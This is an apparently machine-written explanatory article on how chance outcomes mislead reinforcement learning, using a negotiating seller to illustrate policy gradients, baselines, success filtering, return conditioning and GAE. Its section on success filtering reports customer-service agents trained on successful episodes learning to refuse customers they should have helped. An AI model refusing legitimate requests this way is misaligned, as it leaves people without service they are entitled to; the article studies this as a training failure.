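# Outcome luck and misleading reward in multi-agent reinforcement learning

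## Learning from the result of a negotiation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and becomes more likely to repeat the action if the score was high. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-makers share an environment, and each one's score depends on what the others do. For example, when a program learns to sell by haggling with buyers, a high price may come from skilful bargaining or from a buyer who happened to be easy-going, and the program receives the same score either way.

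Outcome luck is the part of a result that comes from chance or other players' choices rather than the agent's own actions. A training method based only on results rewards luck along with skill. Whether this matters depends on how often the luck recurs, how the method compares results, and which opponents the agent meets later.

### Agents, policies and episodes

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent as the program that learns and the environment as everything it interacts with. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action given what it has observed so far. The agent's goal is to maximize the expected sum of rewards, meaning the average over all possible chance outcomes. The policies that matter here assign a probability to each possible action and then draw one at random. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026)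 writes such a policy as $\pi(a \mid h)$, the probability of action $a$ after the history $h$ of earlier actions and observations.

An episode is one complete run, from the first move to the final result. Practitioners also call a sampled episode a rollout. The return is the total reward the agent collects over the episode. In a negotiation, one dialogue is one episode. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained language models as sellers. Each message from the seller was an action, and the buyer's reply was the next observation. Training adjusted the probabilities of only the seller's words.

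The usual formal model for several decision-makers is the stochastic game. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) matches its vocabulary to that of game theory, where an agent is a player, a policy is a strategy and a reward is a payoff. The survey also points out that each agent's best policy depends on the policies of the others. The best way to sell therefore depends on the population of buyers.

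If the buyers never change their behaviour, an agent can treat them as part of the environment and use ordinary single-agent methods, as *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. The environment changes during training if the buyers are learning too. Outcome luck can occur even when they aren't, so the example below uses buyers whose behaviour is fixed.

### Reservation prices, surplus and outcome rewards

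A reservation price is the worst price a party should accept, meaning the least a seller will take or the most a buyer will pay. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, write $s$ for the seller's reservation price and $b$ for the buyer's. Neither side knows the other's reservation price. If $b$ is at least $s$, a deal can leave both sides no worse off, and the surplus is the gap $b - s$. A deal at price $p$ gives the seller $p - s$ and the buyer $b - p$. If there is no deal, each side gets zero.

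Suppose a seller will not accept less than 50 and a buyer will not pay more than 60. The surplus is 10. A sale at 58 gives the seller 8 of it and the buyer 2.

An outcome reward is computed only from how an episode ends, such as the price agreed. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with outcome rewards on six negotiation and scheduling games. The model received one number after an agreement, a walk-away or a timeout, and no reward before then. In their Marketplace game, where the model buys an item, the number is the buyer's share of the surplus. Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers bargained over contracts with seven to ten terms. Their reward was the value of the final contract to the seller on a scale from 0 to 1, or −0.3 if the talks failed, minus small deductions for malformed messages and for prolonging the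 talks.

Tabacof and Joglekar decided against also scoring each message because someone would have to supply a judge or a rule about good concessions, and either would build in the strategy that the policy is supposed to discover. That seems a fair reason, but a single score at the end doesn't show which message earned it.

### A seller and two kinds of buyer

The running example uses the seller above, whose reservation price is 50, and buyers who would all pay up to 60. The buyers are of two types, and the seller cannot tell which type it faces.

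The seller has two ways to play. It can reveal its lowest price at once, which is the careless policy. Or it can probe first, asking what the buyer needs and holding its own limit back, which is the careful policy. A generous buyer does not exploit the disclosure and settles at 58. A tough buyer hears "50" and pays 50. Probing costs the careful seller a little goodwill with the generous buyer, who settles at 57, but it gets 54 out of the tough one. In points of surplus out of 10:

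| | Generous buyer | Tough buyer | Average if half the buyers are generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless seller | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Careful seller | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |

More generally, a generous opponent is one who does not exploit the agent's mistakes. A careless policy does well against generous opponents and badly against tough ones, and has a lower average over the opponents the agent will meet. Openness is not always careless, since a seller who met only generous buyers would be right to name its price and save effort. In this market, openness earns 1.5 points less per sale on average, even though the careless policy has the best single result in the table, 8.

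Language models do play like this before anyone trains them to bargain. Hua and colleagues found that 62% of their untrained buyer's opening messages in Marketplace revealed its reservation price or stated its budget constraint. The untrained buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) opened with offers very close to its budget limit. Hua and colleagues report that training on outcomes essentially eliminated this disclosure, and similar training taught the other buyer to open lower within a dozen rounds of training. Outcome rewards can therefore teach a model to bargain more carefully when its counterparts punish carelessness.

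### How a result changes the policy

A policy gradient is a training method that makes sampled actions more or less likely in proportion to how good their results were. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers, which in a language model are its weights. For any action the agent took, calculus gives the direction in which to nudge $\theta$ so that the action becomes more probable. This direction is the gradient of the logarithm of the action's probability. The method multiplies it by the return, averages over episodes, and takes a small step that way:

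$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, G \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) \,\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $G$ is the return of an episode, $a$ is the action, $h$ is the situation in which the agent took it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes played with the current policy. Amato presents the sampled version, REINFORCE, as one of the simplest policy gradient methods.

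An episode contributes one such term for each action. A language model's actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the sum includes only the model's own tokens. With an outcome reward, every term has the same multiplier. If a seller reveals its limit in the first message and still closes at a high price, the update makes that disclosure more likely, along with everything else the seller wrote.

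The running example is small enough to work through. The seller makes one choice, and a single number $\theta$ sets the probability of careless play through the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve. Say the probability is currently one half. The gradient term is then $+\tfrac12$ when the seller plays carelessly and $-\tfrac12$ when it plays carefully, so a positive update means more carelessness. Four kinds of episode are equally likely:

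- careless, generous buyer: $8 \times \tfrac12 = +4$
- careless, tough buyer: $0 \times \tfrac12 = 0$
- careful, generous buyer: $7 \times (-\tfrac12) = -3.5$
- careful, tough buyer: $4 \times (-\tfrac12) = -2$

The average update is −0.375, which correctly favours careful play, but the largest single update, +4, favours careless play. The returns in this example are never negative, so no episode makes the action it contains less likely. Even the careless sale at 50 leaves the policy unchanged. The method learns that carelessness is worse only because careful play gets larger updates on average.

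The other terms used throughout can all take their numbers from here.

A **baseline** is a number that the method subtracts from the return before the multiplication, so that a poor result makes an action less likely instead of slightly more likely. If the baseline does not depend on the action, it leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates less noisy.

The **advantage** of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in the same situation. A seller that plays carelessly half the time and carefully the other half averages 4.75 points, so careless play has an advantage of −0.75 and careful play has an advantage of +0.75. These figures are averages over buyers, so a careless sale at 58 scores far more than 4.75 points even though careless play has a negative advantage.

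A **critic** is a learned model that predicts the expected result from a given situation or action, often to supply the baseline. Hua and colleagues trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter language model as the critic, alongside the 4-billion-parameter model that negotiated.

Training can only estimate the true average update from the episodes it sampled, and that estimate can be wrong in two ways. **Bias** is the difference between the estimate's average and the true value. **Variance** measures how widely individual estimates scatter around their own average. The four updates above have no bias, since they average to exactly −0.375, the true value. Their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 2.8, more than seven times the size of the quantity they estimate.

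### Where the chance comes from

The first source of chance is the random reservation prices. Bergemann and colleagues draw new prices for each negotiation, and the two prices leave room for a deal in only about 65% of their scenarios. When the surplus, the gap between the two prices, is small, the seller gains little however well it negotiates. Dividing the gain by the surplus removes some of this effect, though a small surplus can still be harder to bargain over than a large one. The running example removes this source of chance by fixing the surplus at 10.

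The result of a negotiation also depends on chance in which opponent an agent faces and how that opponent happens to behave. In a tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran between five language models, OpenAI's o3 sold the same items to different buyers and took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini-2.5-Flash but 67.7% from a copy of itself. A seller that happened to face Gemini-2.5-Flash more often during training would get better results without selling any better. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so even the same buyer won't always answer the same opening in the same way.

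Results also vary because the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution. From the same starting point, a seller can open firmly in one episode and reveal the lowest price it would accept in the next. Training needs this variation, because a seller that always did the same thing would have nothing to compare. But it also means that two episodes can differ in dozens of small choices, most of which had no effect on the price.

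*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) studies software agents whose tools fail at random. It defines the "luck share" as the fraction of the variance in reward that the environment's random draw explains, after averaging out the agent's own sampling. The measure applies to the running example if the buyer's type takes the place of the tool failures. The half-and-half seller averages 7.5 against generous buyers and 2 against tough ones, and the luck share is about 78%.

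The other 22% includes the interaction between the agent's actions and the conditions the environment gives it, so Sakib warns against calling it skill. Here the interaction accounts for most of the 22%. Careless play gains one point over careful play with a generous buyer and loses four with a tough one, so a single number can't measure how good the choice was unless the buyers are specified.

### Two different problems

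One problem is that comparisons between single episodes are noisy. If a careless episode and a careful one each have a randomly drawn buyer, the careless one scores higher whenever its buyer is generous, which is half the time. A single comparison is therefore no better than a coin toss at finding the better policy. This problem is general in multi-agent training. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) notes that an agent's reward still varies significantly given only its own actions, because it also depends on what other agents do, and that this variability makes the gradient noisier. With the right mix of buyers, the errors fall on both sides of the true value, and the task is to get a steadier estimate from a limited number of episodes.

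An unrepresentative set of opponents causes a different problem. Suppose nine in ten of the training buyers are generous, so that careless play averages 7.2 points a sale and careful play 6.7. Even with no noise in training, the seller would learn to reveal its price, which is the better choice against those buyers. In a market where half the buyers are tough, however, that seller earns 4 points a sale when it could have earned 5.5. More training episodes reduce the noise in the comparison, but here they only reinforce the wrong behavior. A better baseline or critic does not help either, because the error comes from the mix of training buyers and not from the estimate of the average.

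Researchers often build this gap into their experiments deliberately. In *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), each training episode draws an opponent from one set, and each test episode draws from a second set with no opponents in common. The agent maximizes its average return against the first set, and the researchers check its success against the second afterwards.

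Tabacof and Joglekar also trained against one pair of buyers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and tested against another, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. One version of their smallest seller, trained with unusually large update steps, improved its pooled score by 0.050, but most of the gain came against Terra, the test buyer from the same model family as the training buyers. It scored 0.175 higher against Terra than against Sonnet, compared with gaps of 0.032 to 0.079 for the other versions of that seller. An average over opponents can therefore rise mainly because of improvement against one of them. With only one test model per family, the experiment cannot show whether the gain depended on the model family or on something specific to Terra. It also does not show that the training buyers were generous.

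## When a lucky result teaches a lasting mistake

Outcome luck slows learning but does no lasting harm if the opponent is drawn anew for each training episode, independently of what the agent does, and the policy gradient takes small steps. Lucky and unlucky results then cancel in the average update, and the policy gradient follows that average to the right answer. This can be proved, so an agent can learn a lasting mistake from luck only if one of the proof's conditions fails.

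### Why luck averages out

Let $z$ stand for everything in an episode that the agent doesn't control, such as the buyer's type, and let $r(a,z)$ be the result when the agent takes action $a$. Averaging over $z$ gives $q(a)$, the expected result of that action. The luck in an episode is the gap $r(a,z) - q(a)$. If $z$ is independent of $a$, the gap averages to zero for every action and drops out of the average update:

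$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(a,z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) \,\right] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, q(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a q(a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) = \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

The middle step holds because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability. The result is the gradient of the expected return. On average, the seller therefore learns as if it had seen only the figures 4 and 5.5, rather than outcomes with particular buyers. The same argument applies at each decision in a longer negotiation, given the history so far. If the seller's own words cause a concession, the concession is part of $q(a)$ and is not luck.

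Subtracting a baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the action changes nothing on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) \,\right] = b \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always sum to one, so an update that pushed every action up equally would leave the policy unchanged. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to show that penalizing failed episodes moves the policy, on average, in the same direction as rewarding successful ones. In the running example, subtracting 4.75 from every result changes the four updates to +1.625, −2.375, −1.125 and +0.375. Their average is still −0.375, which favours careful play.

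Careful play earns more on average, even though a careless sale beats a careful one half the time. The careless sale's average margin is 2.5 points when it wins and 5.5 when it loses. A method that recorded only which sale did better would miss this difference. Rescaling results before the update, for example by dividing by a group's standard deviation, can lose the same information.

Averaging also takes a manageable number of episodes here. With no baseline, the noise in the average update shrinks to the size of the true update after about 56 sales. After 225 sales, the noise is half the size of the true update, and the average points the wrong way only about 2% of the time.

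All of this assumes that chance events are drawn anew in each episode. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pick stocks from daily news, with market returns as the reward. They report that training on raw returns leads a model to memorize the stocks that did well during the training period, which they attribute to noise in the returns. Noise alone would not have this effect if every episode drew a new market history, but there is only one. The training days ran from July 2024 to June 2025, and the model produced eight answers to each prompt, all scored against the same price movements. A stock that rose by chance rose for all eight, so sampling more answers only strengthens the model's preference for it. The same would happen to a seller trained on a fixed set of recorded negotiations.

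### Early commitment

The proof describes the average update from one fixed policy. After each update, the new policy determines which actions the agent tries next, and a few lucky results can make one action so likely that the agent stops trying the others.

Suppose the seller starts with a 50% probability of careless play, uses no baseline, and adds each update to $\theta$ at full size, which is a very large step for this problem. If its first sale is a careless one to a generous buyer, $\theta$ rises from 0 to 4 and the probability of careless play rises to 98%. Later careless sales at 58 raise it further, and careless sales at 50 leave it unchanged. Roughly a third of sellers in this position would go another thousand sales without a single careful one. If the seller instead multiplied each update by 0.01, the same first sale would raise the probability only to 51%, and later sales could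 easily correct it.

An agent can commit too early to a bad action even when rewards aren't random. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied a choice between one action that always pays 1 and another that always pays 0. The agent learned by natural policy gradient, which accounts for how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. Here, this means dividing each update by the probability of the sampled action. The baseline was −1, so even the action that paid 0 scored 0 − (−1) = 1 and became more likely whenever the agent tried it. At three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs got stuck on that action. The only luck in these runs was in which action the agent sampled early on.

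Chung and colleagues show that choosing the baseline that gives the least noisy updates can leave an agent stuck on an action that isn't the best. With three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, natural policy gradient with the minimum-variance baseline can settle permanently on the action worth 0.7, while a different baseline with higher variance always leads to the best action. The minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, and then every try of the second-best action makes the agent more likely to repeat it, whereas a baseline between 0.7 and 1 makes repeating it less likely. Similarly, in a simulated four-room maze, agents with lower baselines settled on a fixed way of acting sooner and tended to get stuck on worse ones. So a baseline can affect what an agent learns for reasons other than noise, even though it never changes the average update.

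In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei and colleagues (2023) prove that natural policy gradient without a baseline can commit early to a worse action and stay with it, but that it reaches the best action with probability one when the baseline is the policy's own average result, the usual choice. The average update is the same with or without this baseline, and the variance is unbounded in both cases, so variance reduction can't explain the difference.

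Without a baseline, the probability of trying anything else shrinks exponentially as the agent repeats an action, so fast that the agent may never try anything else again. With the policy's average reward as a baseline, the updates shrink toward zero as the policy nears certainty, because the average approaches the repeated action's own reward. The probability of trying something else then falls no faster than $1/t$ after $t$ repetitions. Because the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, the agent is certain to try an alternative eventually.

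In the running example, ordinary policy gradient gives the same protection if the seller subtracts its average reward, initially 4.75, from each reward. The lucky first sale then raises the probability of carelessness to 84% instead of 98%, and the policy's average reward drops to about 4.25. From then on, a careless sale counts as +3.75 with a generous buyer and −4.25 with a tough one, so carelessness becomes less likely on average even if the seller never tries anything else.

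Even an agent that eventually settles on the best action can take a long time to get there. In one simulation, Mei and colleagues gave the agent 20 actions and very noisy rewards, and started it with an 88% probability of taking the second-best action. It needed about 8 million updates to move to the best action, which was worth only 0.02 more. The theory also assumes that the agent knows its true average result, which has to be estimated in real training. Ordinary policy gradient is less likely to get stuck permanently. Chung and colleagues prove that it reaches the better action in their two-action problem, but in their experiments it could still stay near the worse action for the whole run.

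Something similar happens in training language models to carry out long tasks. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines GiGPO, a method that finds states shared by several rollouts and compares what followed. In the paper's illustration, seven of eight rollouts take action A from the same state, and six of them succeed. The eighth takes action B and also succeeds. B gets the better score because its success rate is 100% and A's is 86%, even though B was tried only once. The share of comparison points with such lopsided evidence rose from 9% to 28% during training, because a policy tries alternatives less often as it becomes more certain.

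If B's one attempt had failed, B would have received an equally unreliable penalty, so the error is noise rather than a consistent preference for rare actions. Li and colleagues propose pulling each action's success rate toward the overall rate at that point, most strongly for actions with few attempts. They also reduce the weight of any point where results vary mainly between rollouts that took the same action. Under their formula, this second adjustment would shrink the score differences in the A and B example to about 2% of their original size or less. The changes raised success rates by 5.2 percentage points on household tasks and 7.3 on a shopping task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and by 1.1 and 2.3 points with a 7-billion-parameter model.

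None of these corrections helps with an action that the model never tries. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) reports that language-model agents trained in simulated markets learned which actions their rivals rewarded, but only among those they readily tried. For example, a seller that never probes can't learn that probing is profitable. Chung and colleagues suggest collecting episodes with a separate policy that keeps every action reasonably likely, then reweighting the results to correct for the difference between the two policies. This is practical with two or three actions, but much harder when each action is a whole message.

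### Keeping only the successes

Luck can also cause an error that no amount of data corrects, if training keeps only the good results. In rejection sampling, a model makes many attempts, a filter keeps the best, and the model learns to imitate them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as one of the most widely used methods for fitting language models to human preferences, and one of the least documented. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a standard way to train language-model agents.

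Suppose the seller plays carelessly half the time and keeps only its sales at 58, which are worth 8 points each. All of them are careless sales to generous buyers. A model that imitates them will reveal its lowest price every time and earn 4 points a sale, down from 4.75. More data would only add more sales of the same kind. Because the filter has removed the careless sales at 50, buyers in the filtered set are no longer independent of the seller's choice, and the proof above doesn't apply.

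Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give a formula for what such training learns from unlimited data. If $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the original policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, then imitating only the episodes with return $g$ gives

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

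For careless play and a return of 8, this is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \div \tfrac14 = 1$. The formula rewards an action for its chance of producing the chosen result, and ignores what happens the rest of the time. The outcome therefore depends heavily on where the filter sets the bar:

| Results kept | Careless share after imitation | Average points per sale |
|---|---|---|
| 8 only | 100% | 4 |
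| 7 or more | 50% | 4.75 |
| 4 or more | 33% | 5 |

A low bar helps the seller because it removes only the careless sales at 50, but the seller does worse when the bar is so high that only careless play can reach it.

Best-of-n training keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ attempts, so an attempt needs a higher score to be kept as $n$ grows. If each attempt has its own randomly drawn buyer, sampling more attempts makes the seller worse, because the kept attempt is careless 50% of the time with two attempts, 69% with four, and 90% with eight.

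*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact imitation of successful episodes can never lower the success rate. The guarantee covers only the yes-or-no outcome that defines success, not average earnings. In the example, if success means earning 8 points, the seller's success rate rises from 25% to 50% while its average earnings fall. Russo warns that turning a graded reward into a threshold may not serve the true objective. Filtering is therefore much safer when success really is all or nothing, as with a correct answer to a mathematics problem, than when the result is a price.

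Learning by imitating successes can be slow. In Russo's example, one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the starting policy picks each equally often. One round of imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible improvement. Russo also points out that successful episodes contain both good actions and "lucky draws" from the environment, and that a policy can copy only the actions. In a negotiation, the other side's replies add this kind of luck, but the environment adds none when a language model writes an answer on its own, because each new token is just added to the text.

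The bar causes this problem, and a method can work without one. If the seller imitates every sale in proportion to the points it earned, the weights are 8 and 0 for careless sales and 7 and 4 for careful ones. The careless share falls from 50% to 42% after one round, and to about 4% after ten rounds with fresh episodes. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeating this kind of update exactly leads to the best policy available among the actions that the starting policy sometimes takes. That limit matters when methods are mixed, because a single exact round of keeping only the 8s removes careful play completely, and no later round of imitation can bring it back.

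### Asking for a high return

A related family of methods keeps all the episodes but labels each one with its result. The Decision Transformer, for example, learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action from the current situation and the return still to come. To use it, one specifies a high return and takes the actions it predicts. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this fails when the environment involves chance.

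The simplest test is a gambling task with three actions. The first pays 5 or −15 with equal probability, for an average of −5. The second pays 1 or −6 with equal probability, for an average of −2.5. The third always pays 1. The model is trained on recorded data from a player who chooses at random. When asked for a return of 5, it picks the first action, the only one that ever paid 5, and averages −5. It does better when asked for a return of 1, but a third of the recorded episodes that paid 1 were lucky plays of the second action. The model copies that proportion and averages −0.17, although the third action would pay 1 every time. Unlimited data would not change either average.

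In their version of Connect Four, the luck comes from the opponent, which plays perfectly except that it has a 20% chance of failing to place a piece in the rightmost column when it should. The agent moves first and can always win with perfect play, but it can also stack four pieces in the rightmost column and hope the opponent doesn't block. Half the recorded data came from a nearly perfect player and half from one that always played on the right. A quick win on the right looks just as good in the data as a well-played one, although the same moves usually lose. The unblocked column plays much the same role here as the generous buyer did for the careless seller.

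Paster and colleagues prove a theorem about which labels are safe to ask for. Let $I(\tau)$ be the label of an episode $\tau$, let $s_t$ be the state at step $t$, and let $z$ now stand for the requested label. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the agent achieves $z$ every time if and only if

$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1},\, I(\tau) = z)$$

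Knowing the label must not help anyone predict how the environment will respond. The label "played carefully" meets this condition because it gives no information about the buyer, but "sold at 58" does not, because it shows that the buyer was generous. An early draft of the theorem required independence only given the most recent state and action. Dichotomy of Control, a paper on a related method, found a counterexample, and the corrected theorem uses the whole history.

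The remedy, ESPER, builds safe labels in three stages. First, one network sorts the recorded episodes into clusters, while another learns to predict the environment's next response from the cluster. The sorting network learns to make that prediction harder while keeping the clusters informative about the agent's actions. ESPER then computes the average return in each cluster. Finally, it trains the policy to act given the situation and this average, instead of the episode's actual return. In the bargaining example, ideal clusters would separate careless sales from careful ones and label them 4 and 5.5. Requesting 5.5 would then produce careful play.

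The researchers compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the average value of each action. They also included a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The best possible average score is 1 on every task, and each figure is an average over three training runs:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
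|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's score in Connect Four is uncertain. The paper lists 0.80 among the best scores, but reports in its discussion that the return-conditioned agent averaged no more than 0.2, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. ESPER is ahead either way, but whether the Decision Transformer beats CQL depends on which figure is right. In the game 2048, the return-conditioned agent did no better with twenty times as much data, and this lack of improvement is what one would expect if the problem is selection rather than noise.

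ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment responds, and Paster and colleagues warn that its competing networks can be sensitive to training settings. Its averages also describe the opponents in the recorded data, so they would mislead an agent that later faced tougher ones.

Dichotomy of Control, which Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues published later in 2022, has the same goal but uses a different method. It gives the policy a learned summary of how the episode will go, and limits how much information that summary can contain about chance events in the environment.

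Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that choosing a more sensible target doesn't always help. Suppose the recorded player takes a good action 1% of the time and a bad one otherwise, and that the good action succeeds 99% of the time and the bad one 1%. Lucky successes of the bad action are then exactly as common as ordinary successes of the good one, so a model asked for success picks each action half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, which is far better than the recorded player's rate of about 2% but only about half what it would achieve by always taking the good action. Collecting fresh episodes and repeating the process would fix this case, but that isn't possible with a fixed set of recordings.

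### Success filtering in language-model agents

Yu and colleagues encountered the problem in a 2026 experiment with customer-service agents. They trained a language model with GRPO, a method that compares attempts at the same task. On successful episodes only, they also trained the model to predict its own next few actions. This addition raised the success rate from 17.5% to 29.4% in a simulated retail shop but lowered it from 26.2% to 16.2% in a simulated airline.

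Here, luck determined which task the agent drew. In 38% of the airline tasks, the right response was to leave the database unchanged, usually by refusing a request, compared with 4.4% of the retail tasks. Early in training, the model succeeded on 52% of these airline tasks and 8.9% of those that required a change. At those rates, nearly four in five successful episodes left the database unchanged. Conversations in the two kinds of task often looked almost the same up to the decisive point. For example, the agent should cancel a booking in one task but refuse in another because the customer demands too large a refund.

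Yu and colleagues conclude that the added objective led the agent to also refuse customers it should have helped. They did not test this explanation separately, for instance by balancing the two kinds of task, but the contrast with the retail shop supports it. As the agent refused more often, it succeeded less often on the tasks that required action, and refusals made up an even larger share of the successful episodes it learned from.

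## Value baselines and generalized advantage estimation

In a longer negotiation, a policy's expected return depends on how the talks have gone so far. The usual baseline is therefore the state value $V(s)$, the average return from situation $s$ onward under the current policy. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that using the exact advantage as the multiplier in a policy gradient gives almost the lowest possible variance. In practice the exact advantage is unknown, and the return minus $V(s)$ is a single noisy sample of it.

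### The value baseline in the running example

If the seller plays carelessly half the time, $V$ is 4.75. After subtracting $V$, a careless sale scores +3.25 with a generous buyer and −4.75 with a tough one, and a careful sale scores +2.25 and −0.75. The variance of the update falls from 7.92 to 2.28, the lowest any constant baseline can give in this example, while its average stays at −0.375. About 16 sales, instead of 56, are enough to reduce the noise to the size of the true update.

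But careful play is still punished when the buyer is tough. The seller earned 4 points and could not have done better, since this buyer would have paid nothing above the seller's limit if the seller had disclosed it. Yet the score of −0.75 makes probing less likely. Half of all episodes now push the seller toward carelessness, compared with a quarter without a baseline. The updates still favor careful play on average because those toward carelessness are smaller than those toward care.

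All the remaining variance comes from which buyer is drawn. The value baseline averages over buyers, so it can't remove this variance. The next section covers baselines that can remove it because they also depend on what the other player did.

In real training, a critic has to learn $V$, usually by fitting its predictions to the returns of past episodes. Errors in a baseline are fairly harmless. If the critic predicted 6 instead of 4.75, the average update would still be −0.375 and the variance would be 2.67. One precaution is to compute the policy update before refitting the critic on the same episodes. Schulman and colleagues point out that if the critic had memorized those episodes, it would predict every result perfectly, including the part due to luck, and the policy would have nothing to learn from.

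### Temporal-difference residuals and GAE

A critic can do more than supply a baseline. Its prediction changes as an episode unfolds, and the changes show where the result was won or lost. The temporal-difference residual measures the change at one step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, which is commonly set to 1 in language-model training. With an outcome reward and no discount, the residual before the last step is the change in the predicted result. At the last step, it is the actual result minus the last prediction.

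Suppose the critic is exact and makes one prediction before the seller's message and another between the message and the buyer's answer. Its first prediction is 4.75. Disclosure lowers the prediction to 4 and probing raises it to 5.5, so the first residual is −0.75 for disclosure and +0.75 for probing, which is exactly the advantage of each. The second residual is entirely luck in the buyer's answer, which moves the result up or down by 4 points after a disclosure and by 1.5 points after probing.

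Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the residuals, giving less weight to later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Schulman and colleagues derive the formula as a weighted average of estimates that follow the real episode for one step, two steps, three steps and so on before relying on the critic for the rest. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the full return minus the value baseline. At $\lambda = 0$, only the first residual counts. In the example, with an exact critic:

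| $\lambda$ | Careless, generous | Careless, tough | Careful, generous | Careful, tough | Variance of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.25 | −4.75 | +2.25 | −0.75 | 2.28 |
| 0.95 | +3.05 | −4.55 | +2.18 | −0.68 | 2.06 |
| 0.5 | +1.25 | −2.75 | +1.50 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 | 0 |

$\lambda = 0$ looks ideal here only because the critic is accurate, which keeps the average update at −0.375 in every row. Real critics make errors. Suppose this one overrates disclosure, predicting 6 points after it instead of 4. At $\lambda = 0$, the average update becomes +0.125, so the seller learns to be careless, and playing more episodes doesn't fix this. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the average is −0.35, close to the correct value, because the real results correct most of the critic's error.

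Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem, since more data can't correct it. They also note that a $\lambda$ below 1 causes bias only if the critic is inaccurate, whereas a $\gamma$ below 1 causes it even if the critic is accurate. In their tests on simulated robots, a $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and $\lambda = 0$ did badly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.95 as a common starting point, which leaves about 90% of the luck in the example.

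### Why games stay noisy

Fan and Farina (2026) argue in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that the noise GAE leaves behind is a particular problem in games with hidden information. They study agents trained against copies of themselves (self-play) with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They treat every source of chance as a player's move, with a fictitious player called Nature dealing the cards.

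With an exact critic, each residual equals the advantage of whichever move came next. The residuals after the agent's own move average to zero, so they add no information about it, but each one adds noise unless the later move was certain or every possible move was worth the same. When a single agent learns a task alone, this noise fades during training because the randomness in its policy is mostly exploration. It persists in games such as poker, where good play stays random because a predictable player loses.

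Their example is matching pennies. The first player secretly picks heads or tails, the second player then picks, and the first player wins 1 point if the two match and loses 1 if they don't. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the second player picks each side half the time, so heads and tails are both worth exactly 0 to the first player. But GAE with $\lambda = 1$ scores the choice of heads as +1 or −1, depending on what the second player picked. If the second player could see the first choice, it would always pick the other side, and a critic that accounted for this would leave no noise in the advantage estimate.

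### Q-boosting

Fan and Farina's remedy, Q-boosting, uses a critic that predicts the result of each possible move. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the predicted return after move $a$ in state $s$. The state value is then the average of these predictions over the moves that the player might make:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$$

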